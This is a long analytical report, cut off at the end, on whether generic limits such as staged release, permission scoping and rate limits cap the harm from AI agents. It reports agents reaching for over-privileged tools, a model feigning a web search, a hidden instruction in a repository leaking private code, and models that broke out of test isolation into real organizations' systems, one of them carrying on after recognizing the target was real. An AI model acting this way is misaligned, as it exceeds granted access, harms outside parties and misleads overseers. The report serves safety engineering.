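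By this rule, 3,000 clean runs support a rate below 1 in 1,000. That figure is an upper limit, though in medicine such limits are sometimes confused with estimates. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug companies that use the rule to classify side effects never seen in trials may make those effects look more common than they are. But after *n* clean runs, the next *n* could still contain three harmful ones on average.

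The rule gives no information about severity. A record of 3,000 clean runs is as compatible with a first failure that costs $10 as with one that costs $10 million, so a clean record bounds the expected loss only when combined with a ceiling on severity. The coding agent could lose its company at most $3,700 per run, which at 300 runs a year gave an annual ceiling of $1.11 million. One clean year puts the failure rate below 1 in 100, which lowers the limit on the next year's expected loss to 300 × 0.01 × $3,700 = $11,100. Ten clean years lower it to $1,110.

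A run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask, when a study reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The runs must also be independent. If 30 customers each repeat one task 100 times, the company has 3,000 runs but perhaps only 30 independent trials, which would support a harm rate below 1 in 10.

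### Slow harms and hidden ones

This approach works if hazards appear early, at small scale and in a form that people can recover from, and if the system stays the same between trials. Slow harms do not meet the first condition. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of leaded gasoline, which made engines run more smoothly. A laboratory trial could not have revealed the harm, which took decades of large-scale use to appear. Similarly, if an AI service expands from 1 percent of its users to all of them in three months, and a harm takes two years to appear, everyone will have been using the service for 21 months before the first sign.

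Defenders reply that developers can make the stages longer, and the standards profile recommends the longest evaluations for models beyond the current frontier, since some dangerous properties take time to discover. But it is hard to choose the length without some idea of the hazard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which supports layered safeguards and staged release, says that the layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use and may do less about systemic risks.

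Wentworth also argues that fixing visible failures can make the remaining ones harder to see. Software developers who lose pay whenever their program reports an error will soon write programs that fail silently, and Wentworth expects training on human approval to have the same effect on AI. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies that careful iteration might still work, even with thousands of copies of a human-level AI. It puts the chance that iteration survives sudden jumps in ability at roughly 75 percent, deception at 50 percent, and confusion about what to aim for at 30 percent, which multiply to about 11 percent. The paper therefore agrees with Wentworth that iteration would probably fail, but disagrees about whether anyone can know that in advance.

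OpenAI's general case for iterative deployment assumes that capabilities grow continuously, not in sudden jumps. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which the company says that if capabilities do grow this way, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI's long-running model only partly fits this argument. Earlier models gave up when they hit the limits of a sandbox, but this one kept trying, so experience with them had not prepared the company for it. But limited use did expose the change before wider release.

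### Rare harms

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, a system would have to operate for 30 million years without such an event to show, from its record alone, that its risk is below that threshold. No staged release can provide that much operation, and the sketch relies instead on evidence that the system lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event.

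Developers can gather evidence faster by simulating the release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehavior, including kinds that nobody had named. In a retrospective test, the method would have caught a new behavior in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

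If a kind of misbehavior never appears in about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would put its rate below 1 in 233,000. Williams and colleagues use a weaker limit, about 1 in 35,000, because they assume their audit reliably notices a new kind of misbehavior only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. They acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that failure would happen about ten times a day. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for the bias, but this too could miss failures that arise only when a model gains new abilities or tools.

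### Frequent updates

The rule of three applies only to the system that produced the record, and AI developers change their systems often. Lee and colleagues point out that a company using someone else's model may not control when it changes. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of extremist content in ChatGPT's replies rose about 18-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 0.1 to 2 per 100,000. Feedback from use can also change the next version. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) warns that when users' choices about which outputs to keep shape later training data, those choices act as a hidden reward that may work against safety training.

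Lee and colleagues propose comparing each version with the last and approving the update if safety has not become significantly worse. This test is weak for rare harms. If an update raises the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, 1,000 runs of each version will produce on average about 0.1 failures before the update and 1 after, a difference that no statistical test could reliably detect.

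Simulation helps here, though not dependably. Among kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, Williams and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time, but they underestimated GPT-5.4's rate of the calculator habit by a factor of 21. Across all 20 kinds, their forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. That is somewhat reassuring for defenders, since it means many rates carry over from one version to the next.

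If a company updates its system every month and gets 3,000 runs from each version, it cannot show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from any single version's record. To show a lower rate, it has to pool the records of several versions, and whether the versions are similar enough to pool depends on the kind of failure it is worried about.

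## The view that hazards must be named before a limit means anything

Safety engineers start by listing hazards. As Feakins and colleagues describe, they record them in a hazard log and keep the log current until the company retires the system. On this view, a limit is always a limit on something in particular. Aircraft engineers can test what a bird strike does to a propeller because someone identified bird strikes as a hazard, and they learn from the test how strong the propeller has to be. If nobody can say what a limit should stop, it is hard to test the limit or know where to set it.

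Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and many other industries followed. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI leave out much of the established method. Developers tend to write them around the time of release and argue mostly that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their planes, but they base the claim of safety on design decisions throughout development. Safety cases for AI do name hazards, usually catastrophic ones tied to what the model can do, but Feakins and colleagues object that the list is short and comes too late to affect the design.

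Feakins and colleagues' own worked example has a gap too. Its top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it supports this by addressing two hazardous events: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They say these are two of many. An argument of this form proves its top claim only if the list is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends stating that assumption as an explicit "completeness claim" and including at least one threat that nobody in the literature discusses. This is good practice, but a team still can't check its list against threats nobody has thought of.

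Engineers prefer an incomplete list of hazards to a limit that supposedly covers everything, because they doubt anyone can say how much harm the limit allows without first doing a hazard analysis.

### What lies beyond the channel

The channel argument needs a maximum loss for each channel, and that loss depends on what the channel leads to. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. This agent might have the same permission as an agent at an online shop, to change files in a repository. The worst result might be a day of lost orders at the shop but a worker injured by a robot at RobotCorp, where stopping the agent would not remove faulty code from robots that customers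 already own.

To tell these cases apart, somebody has to follow the code from the repository to the factory floor. One engineering method for this is hazard identification (HAZID), a structured brainstorming session that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as a way to identify hazards, their possible triggers, their consequences and the existing controls. Whoever fills in a channel's maximum loss has to answer much the same questions about consequences. The paper also criticizes AI companies' safety frameworks for focusing on what models can do, because this can obscure how configuration, access and integration with other systems affect the risk.

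The necessary knowledge is often split between a company like RobotCorp, which knows what its code controls, and the model's developer, which knows what the model can do. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from building a developer's safety case for the model into their own, but that developers do not currently provide one. A customer who sets a maximum loss for a channel is therefore partly guessing about the system that will use it.

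### Why the same event does different amounts of harm

An earthquake in a desert may hurt nobody, while one of the same strength under a city of weak brick buildings can kill thousands. Disaster researchers therefore separate the event from the conditions where it happens. *Disaster risk* (2017), from the United Nations' disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), defines risk as a function of the hazard, the exposure of people and property to it, their vulnerability, and their capacity to cope.

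Shang and colleagues apply this separation to AI agents in AURA-Eval. The test varies the intensity of the harm, which belongs to the action itself, and five conditions under which the action takes place. Suppose an agent sends an email it shouldn't have sent. The intensity is higher if the message contains a leaked password instead of a scheduling error. If the message goes to the whole staff instead of one colleague, or to a child instead of an experienced adult, only the conditions are worse.

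A typical limit fixes one of these factors. Suppose an agent may send at most 100 messages a day, and one day all 100 give the wrong dose for a medicine. If the recipients are pharmacists, of whom perhaps 1 in 100 would act without checking, the expected result is one wrong dose. If they are patients living alone, and half follow the advice, it is 50. The same mistake under the same limit therefore leads to 50 times as many expected wrong doses. The harm also depends on whether someone is nearby to notice the symptoms, which disaster researchers call coping capacity.

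A study by Shang and colleagues gives operators a reason not to rely on the agent to adjust for such differences itself. The researchers edited records of agents at work, changing one condition at a time while leaving the user's request alone. Of 86 cases in which an agent had originally acted safely, it acted unsafely in 45 after the edit removed any chance for someone to review the action first. In one scenario, models that had at first held back customers' personal data shared it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and become unavailable, although the data were just as sensitive as before. Increasing the number of people or files affected turned 14 of 78 safe cases unsafe. The samples are small, and each test covers only the agent's next step.

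### Small messages with large effects

A limit on the size of a channel seems more robust because it applies to everything that passes through, but it protects large databases much better than short secrets. Suppose a company lets an agent send out at most 1,000 bytes a day, about half a page of text. Stealing a database of ten million customers, with 200 bytes on each, would take about 5,500 years. A 16-character password is only 16 bytes, so the agent could leak 62 of them on the first day.

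A single word is enough to tell a technician that a power line is dead and safe to touch. The harm from a message depends on what the recipient does with it, and that has no fixed relation to the message's length.

Limits on size work when the thing to protect is itself large. For example, the EU's rules for advanced AI models suggest limiting the rate of output from systems that can reach a model's unreleased parameters, because a thief needs all or most of a very large file. That limit makes sense because somebody first named the hazard, theft of the parameters, and saw that the file's size makes that theft easier to prevent.

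### How the EU combines the two approaches

Those rules belong to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. According to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a company that follows it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

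The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, starts from a list of hazards. A company that signs it first compiles the risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and works out which of them are systemic. It must also assess four specified risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or accidents
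- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Staged access is one of the suggested safeguards.

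The method is generic in how companies decide what belongs on the list. The Code gives six characteristics that help make a risk systemic, and none of them refers to a particular hazard. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach. It may materialize too fast for countermeasures, set off other risks, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. A few actors or events may also be able to cause disproportionate harm, which is the problem with small messages. Reach corresponds to the exposed population, and difficulty of reversal to reversibility. Speed is relevant to duration, since nobody can cut short a harm that ends before they notice it. The Code's list of risk sources also includes the model's access to tools, its number of users and the vulnerability of the environment it might affect, much as in disaster research.

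These characteristics help companies find and rank risks, but they don't cap any risk. Releasing a model to 1 percent of users first would be a generic limit if a company did it regardless of the model's risks. Under the Code, though, a company does it to make an identified risk acceptable, and uses the scenarios written for that risk to judge whether it is enough. A hazard missing from the list is protected against only to the extent that safeguards for other hazards happen to cover it. To narrow this gap, the Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, monitoring after release and a safety margin in deciding what is acceptable.

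Even careful lists of hazards differ. Stelling and colleagues quote NVIDIA's safety policy, which describes a hazard repository suited to products with well-defined capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, NVIDIA did a separate analysis and named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The first three match the Code's specified risks, but the Code's fourth is loss of control, and it mentions discrimination only among the further risks that companies should consider. The Code's list also covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, so an ordinary agent that deletes a customer's files would normally fall outside it.

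### The worst-case reply

Defenders of generic limits reply that finding the worst case requires knowing the value of what the system can reach, but not how the system might destroy it. Engineers use the same idea. The contents of a warehouse, for example, are worth the same whether a cigarette or a faulty wire starts the fire.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a chemical plant's worst case roughly as the largest release from a single vessel or pipe, meaning the one that would travel farthest before falling to a set level of danger. The plant doesn't have to predict whether corrosion, a forklift or a saboteur will cause the release. EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity* also lets plants count procedures that limit how much a vessel holds, so if they keep a 100-ton tank from being filled beyond 60 tons, its worst case is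 60 tons. That is more lenient than the channel argument, which counts only limits that something other than the system enforces.

The rule still requires some knowledge of the hazard. It applies only to substances that the agency regulates, and the level of danger depends on whether the substance poisons people or explodes. Quantity alone doesn't determine the worst case either, since a smaller vessel may be more dangerous if it is hotter, under more pressure or closer to the edge of the site. The rule also assumes that one vessel fails at a time. Two tanks joined by a closed valve do not count as one, but an attacker who controls an AI agent would try to open the valve.

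Under the chemical rule, then, a plant needn't list the causes of a leak, but it must know what the substance does once it gets out. In ISO/IEC's terms, the chlorine in a tank is a hazard, and the plant has already named it. Engineers are right that a worst-case figure depends on naming hazards in this sense. Defenders of generic limits can accept that and keep most of their position, because for AI systems the causes are harder to predict than the effects. But they still need a way to value whatever the system can reach.

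### Where the reply works and where it fails

A limit set without naming hazards works best for money. A $200 limit on a coding agent's card holds whatever the agent buys, but it doesn't limit harm to others. The agent could use the money to register a web address for a scam, and the victims could lose far more than $200.

Files are harder to value because the loss depends on what the agent does to them. If an agent deletes a clinic's patient records, the loss is the cost of restoring a backup, plus some disruption. If it changes an allergy entry, a patient may receive the wrong drug before anyone notices. If it publishes the records, restoring a backup doesn't undo the harm. The clinic can still value the files by the worst of these three losses, which are far fewer than the hazards that might cause them. The reply holds up well for deletion, but for the other two the clinic has to ask who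 relies on the records and who might obtain them.

The reply starts to fail for disclosure, because the value of information depends on who has it and what they already know. Valuing a leaked password means valuing the system it opens, and perhaps the passwords stored there. A company can limit the harm by changing the password, but a patient can't change a diagnosis. To find the worst case, the clinic would have to imagine who could do the most harm with each record and how, which amounts to hazard analysis.

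The reply is weakest when an agent can influence people, because the maximum loss from a message is the worst thing its recipient could do. Inside a company that loss may be limited. If a clerk can approve one payment a day of up to $10,000, an agent that deceives the clerk can cost the company at most $10,000 a day through payments. But the clerk can also give away secrets or let a stranger into the building, and a public chatbot talks to people whose powers its operator doesn't know. A chatbot that suggests recipes then has the same enormous worst case as one that advises on medicines. To decide which needs stricter limits, the operator has to ask what each is likely to get wrong and who would act on it.

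## Do permission limits cap the severity of harm?

The channel argument depends on permissions more than on any other safeguard, because permissions determine which channels an agent has. Permission limits apply a principle that security engineers call least privilege. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder argued that every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident, an error or an attack without anyone having to predict which will happen.

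Most organizations grant far more than that. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts in cloud systems used only 1 percent of their permissions. It also cites a study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, had more privileges than they needed. The paper's own example is a coding assistant asked to summarize the open bug reports in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user connects the assistant with an older kind of access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Security researchers have reported that an instruction hidden in a public repository could steer such an assistant into publishing its user's private code. A token that let it read only the one repository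 would have prevented this.

### Where engineers can set the limit

Engineers can apply least privilege to an agent at five levels. Suppose an internet provider with 200,000 customers uses an agent to handle billing complaints.

| Level | Limit on the billing agent | What the limit caps |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | It can look up customers and issue refunds, but has no tool for closing accounts | Severity: it cannot cut anyone off |
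| Allowed calls | It can issue a refund only while a complaint is open | Exposed population: only accounts with open complaints |
| Arguments | Each refund is at most $50 | Severity: at most $50 per refund |
| Returned data | A lookup returns one customer's latest invoice | Exposed population: one customer per lookup |
| Inheritance | A sub-agent that translates complaints gets the text and no tools | Keeps the other caps from growing |

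Permission limits cap severity by restricting what the agent can do to a customer, and they cap the exposed population by restricting which customers it can reach. But most of these caps apply to one call at a time. If each lookup returns one customer's record, an agent can still retrieve all 200,000 customers' records through 200,000 permitted lookups. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies the lack of limits on totals across calls as one of the main gaps in existing systems.

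Surapani and colleagues argue that software outside the model should check every call when the agent makes it, because a credential handed over at the start authorizes everything it covers. The check is based on whose request started the task, which agents passed it on, and the call's action and target. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that enforce such limits, including AgenTRIM, which narrows the tools an agent sees at each step, and Progent, which applies written policies to tool calls.

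Authority should only shrink when one agent hands work to another, as in Muruaga's system. Otherwise a program with wide authority may carry out a request for someone who lacks it, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. For example, an intern who isn't allowed to see salaries might get them by asking an agent that uses the personnel director's credentials.

### Why a missing credential works against any agent

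Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades oversight. This is a strong claim, since most safeguards get weaker as agents improve. For example, a monitor that reads an agent's messages has to recognize every harmful one, so a cleverer agent is more likely to find wording that gets through.

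A payroll server that requires a key rejects every request without a valid one, so it doesn't have to judge the agent's intentions. Intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a random key. A key of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10 billion billion years.

The agent's ability matters again if there is a way around the key. The argument therefore needs four conditions:

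- The server checks every request.
- The agent can't find the key anywhere, for example in a file that somebody forgot to delete.
- None of the agent's other credentials opens the same server.
- Nobody who has the key will use it on the agent's behalf.

Withholding a credential caps harm at zero for an agent of any ability, but only while all four conditions hold. These conditions get harder to guarantee as agents improve, because they become better at finding forgotten keys and server flaws and at persuading people.

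### How much task-by-task permissions remove

Companies usually assign permissions by role. An accountant gets all the access that accountants might need, because adjusting it for each task would take too much time. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose permissions for that task in a fraction of a second.

Noyan tested this idea on 600 invented tasks from a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Each permission is worth 1 to 3 points depending on its risk, and all 15 add up to 31. The system grants a permission only if it falls within a fixed ceiling for the department, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks predicts that the task needs it, and it doesn't break a set of rules against dangerous combinations.

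On the 100 held-out test tasks, the department ceilings alone removed 27.9 percent of the risk points. Adding the language model raised this to 84.4 percent, which left an average of 4.85 points per task. Only about 0.5 of those points came from permissions the task didn't need. The others came from permissions the agent needed, so no improvement in the language model could remove them.

The 84.4 percent figure measures authority removed, not harm prevented. It includes permissions the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100 percent. In 23 of the 100 test tasks, the agent lost at least one permission it needed. Noyan's standard for practical use, set before the experiments, allowed fewer than 10 percent of tasks to lose a needed permission and required average precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions.

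All the tasks were also legitimate. The language model chooses the permissions before the agent starts work, so an instruction hidden in a document the agent reads later cannot widen them. But Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the task description can make the model grant too much. Against such an attacker, the only guaranteed removal comes from the department ceilings and the rules against combinations. In the terms used earlier, the 27.9 percent from the ceilings is a true cap, and the rest of the 84.4 percent is a reduction.

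The rules against combining permissions added no measurable benefit while the language model was working. When Noyan removed the model, the rules lowered the ceilings of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent, but blocked 6 to 31 percent of those departments' legitimate tasks. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent would not have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. The tasks were blocked because the rules applied to the permissions each department held, and departments routinely held both. Checking the permissions an agent uses should avoid most of these blocks, but Noyan hasn't tested this.

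### What agents do with permissions they don't need

Unneeded permissions matter more because agents sometimes use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on the 544 scenarios of their ToolPrivBench test. Six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of the scenarios, a finding that Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite.

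Each scenario gives an agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system, with its checks and logs. The other three have far more power, and one writes directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a server down for maintenance. The agent has five turns, and Yang and colleagues count a failure if it uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

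The worst agent, Qwen3-8B, chose over-privileged tools in 64.9 percent of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Temporary errors had a large effect. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. In one small model, it cut the score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Training aimed at the habit of choosing over-privileged tools worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0 percent.

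The 30 percent figure probably understates the problem. Every ordinary tool in ToolPrivBench works on the second call, so an agent that has tried all three once without success still doesn't need a powerful one. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the scenarios on eight models and also counted switches to a powerful tool after all three had failed once. This raised the rate for Kimi K2.5 from 18.0 to 87.3 percent and the rate for GPT-5.2 from 5.7 to 16.0 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched in only 7.9 percent of scenarios, but it finished just 19.9 percent of the tasks because it usually stopped and reported the errors.

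The rerun also tested a simple remedy, labeling each tool with how much power it has. On most models, labels alone mainly made the agent try more of the ordinary tools before switching to a powerful one. Adding an instruction to use the least power worked better. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1 percent of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8 percent. That was the largest gain, but the model still failed or used a powerful tool in nearly half the scenarios.

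Both studies used simulated tools, and neither tested the newest models. Using a powerful tool also isn't harmful in itself, since it may do what the user wanted. But an operator who wants to state a maximum loss should assume that the agent will use the most powerful tool it has. Removing that tool caps the severity of harm, while labels and training only make the agent use it less often.

### When safe permissions add up to an unsafe one

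*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) makes the more basic objection that least privilege limits the permissions of one identity at a time, while agents can combine, approve and amplify permissions across a workflow. A reviewer who checks each permission separately may approve all of them and still end up with a dangerous system.

Suppose an accounting firm has 2,000 client files and each leaked file would cost about $150, so the worst leak, of all the files, would cost about $300,000. The firm considers three permissions for its agent: reading the client files, reading email from strangers, and sending email to anyone. The table assumes that outsiders can't see the agent's work in any other way.

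| Permissions held | Worst leak of client files | What could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | $0 | Nothing |
| Client files and strangers' email | $0 | Nothing |
| Strangers' email and sending | $0 | Nothing |
| Client files and sending | $300,000 | The agent's own mistake or flaw |
| All three | $300,000 | The agent's own mistake or flaw, or an instruction from any stranger |

The channel argument's fourth premise fails again here, since the separate maximum losses add up to $0. In the table, the permissions to read files and send email together determine how severe the worst case is. Permission to read strangers' email doesn't change the worst case but makes it more likely, because anyone with the firm's address can now try to cause it.

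Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa adopt the popular "rule of two", under which an agent may not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and an external channel in one session. The rule therefore allows an agent to read client files and send email, as long as it reads no untrusted input. It protects well against hidden instructions, the hazard its designers had in mind. But if the hazard is a flaw in the agent itself, the worst leak is still $300,000. To cap the leak whatever the hazard, the firm would have to separate the files from the outgoing email.

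Withdrawing an agent's read access before letting it publish isn't enough to separate the two permissions, because the agent may still have a file's contents in memory. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's design, like Muruaga's system, therefore keeps a record of each session, which sub-agents inherit. In their simulation of an attack, a hijacked agent got read access to eight private repositories, but the system refused its request to publish anything, even after the access had expired. The design is a proposal with invented settings, so the simulation illustrates the rule but doesn't test it on a real agent.

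The firm could also split the three permissions among three agents, but that doesn't help if the agent with the files can pass their contents to the agent that sends email. Parisel therefore treats each agent as holding its own permissions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others. An operator could use the combined set to calculate a maximum loss for the group, but that maximum may be very high. If every agent in a company can message every other, each one counts as holding all the company's permissions. The maximum loss is useful only if the company also limits which agents can communicate.

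Approvals create a similar problem. In one of Parisel's examples, an agent wants access to a release that a second agent must authorize. The first agent can't authorize anything, but it writes the evidence the second agent reads before deciding. Both agents stay within their individual limits, but Parisel's method still flags the pair.

### Parisel's measure of blast radius

Earlier definitions of blast radius count what one failure can reach. Parisel instead measures the distance between two actions in a tree that represents the company, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, then departments, and the individual files and systems at the bottom:

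> *d* = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0 and a division has depth 1. *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for the more sensitive of the two resources. If *F* stays the same, each extra level that the resources share divides the distance by four.

Suppose the accounting firm keeps its client files in one division and both mailboxes in another. The files are confidential, with a multiplier of 1.75, and the mailboxes are ordinary, with a multiplier of 1.2.

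- Client files and sending: 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875
- Client files and strangers' email: 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875
- Strangers' email and sending: 1.2 × 1/8 = 0.15

In Parisel's worked example, no agent should span more than 0.5, so an agent with all three permissions would correctly fail the check. But an agent that can only read the client files and strangers' email would fail with the same score, although it can't leak anything. If the firm moved outgoing email into the same division as the files, the distance between them would fall to 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.219. An agent that can read the files and send email would then pass, although the worst leak would still be $300,000.

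The distance measure depends on the company's structure and on how sensitive its resources are, so it can't cap the severity of harm. Parisel says it isn't a severity measure. For example, reading a database and deleting it have a distance of zero because they concern the same resource. The theory also gives no numerical bound for agents working together.

The method can also miss a link between agents. Suppose the agent with the client files writes summaries to a shared folder, and the agent that sends email reads them there. For agents connected through a shared resource, Parisel compares only what the first can write with what the second can read. Here both are the same folder, so the score is zero and the method finds no link. If the two agents could message each other directly, it would compare all their permissions and find the link. The limit on each agent's own span might still catch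 one of them. Parisel presents the method as a way to find combinations that deserve review, and it is more convincing for that purpose than as a guarantee.

### A limit that was not there

In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of tests in which its models try to break into simulated computer systems, looking for runs that had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), six runs, in three incidents, had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the partner that provided the test environments had left the connection open.

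In the most serious incident, the models obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the victims included a company that the model had no information about. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations. Neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

The rate of six runs in 141,006, about one in 23,500, measures only likelihood. The isolation was supposed to cap harm to outsiders at zero, but in these six runs it set no cap. The other runs aren't evidence that the isolation held, because an open connection does no harm until a model uses it.

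Nobody had given the models credentials for the three organizations' systems, but the models got in because the organizations' defenses didn't stop them. This violated the condition that the server must refuse everyone without a valid key. Anthropic could not have guaranteed that condition, since the servers belonged to other people.

Once the isolation failed, the harm depended on how each model behaved. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 noticed signs of the real internet but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. Still, a generic limit is supposed to hold whichever model is running, and here the model made a difference.

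Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. Engineers can check for open connections before a test but not for flaws nobody knows about, so even a carefully verified limit may fail against a capable model.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its partners to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation, to keep keys outside the environment, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before testing begins. It also searched records of its internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none had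 led to a compromise of outside systems.

The company also mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Testers there deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and it then took a series of unauthorized actions online. No permission limit failed. Open internet access is a single permission, but nobody can state the maximum loss it could lead to, because it lets a model reach every poorly defended system connected to the internet.

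### What the limits cap

Permission limits cap the severity of harm. An agent can't cause a harm that requires a permission neither it nor any agent it can influence has. The most severe harm possible is the worst that could be done with all the permissions these agents hold together. Operators often can't quantify this maximum if the agents can message people or use the open internet. Similarly, limits on which records the agents can reach cap the number of people exposed through those records.

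Likelihood and duration have no cap. An agent may misuse a permitted action on any run, and may continue until somebody notices.

Even the caps on severity and exposure assume that every route to the outside passes through the software that enforces the limit. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa call this the most demanding assumption in their design, because that software can count only the authority it has issued. The July incidents show how easily the assumption can be false without anyone knowing, so an operator should assume that untested isolation provides no cap.

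## Do rate limits and circuit breakers cap total harm or only its speed?

A rate limit slows an agent that keeps misusing a permitted action. Whether it also limits the total harm depends on two other quantities:

> total harm ≤ permitted harm per system per day × days until someone stops it × number of systems

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents that pay invoices. Each can pay out at most $500 a day, and a flaw makes all of them pay a fraudster. If the company stops them after three days, it loses at most $500 × 3 × 10,000 = $15 million. If it stops them after 30 days, it can lose up to $150 million, even though no agent exceeded its limit.

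The maximum loss also depends on how the limit is defined. If each allowance resets at midnight, a three-day period that starts at noon includes parts of four calendar days, so the maximum loss is $20 million. Counting over a rolling 24 hours avoids this. The number of systems is also easy to overlook. Operators often set limits per agent or per account, so anyone who can open more accounts can raise the total. A single allowance of $1 million a day for the whole fleet would cap the three-day loss at $3 million, however many agents shared it.

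The inequality needs a limit in units of harm, so it rarely works for messages, which seldom have a known maximum loss.

### Three kinds of limit in stock markets

Financial markets have the longest public record of such limits. US stock trading has three kinds, and none of them depends on knowing why orders or prices have gone wrong:

- Brokers must check orders before sending them to an exchange. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, requires controls designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital threshold.
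- Exchanges pause trading in a single stock under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. For large stocks, the price may not move more than 5 percent from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.
- Exchanges halt the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls too far below the previous day's close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13 percent, unless it is already 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

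The first kind limits what one firm can do. The other two interrupt everyone, and because they react to prices, some harm has already happened by the time they start.

### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

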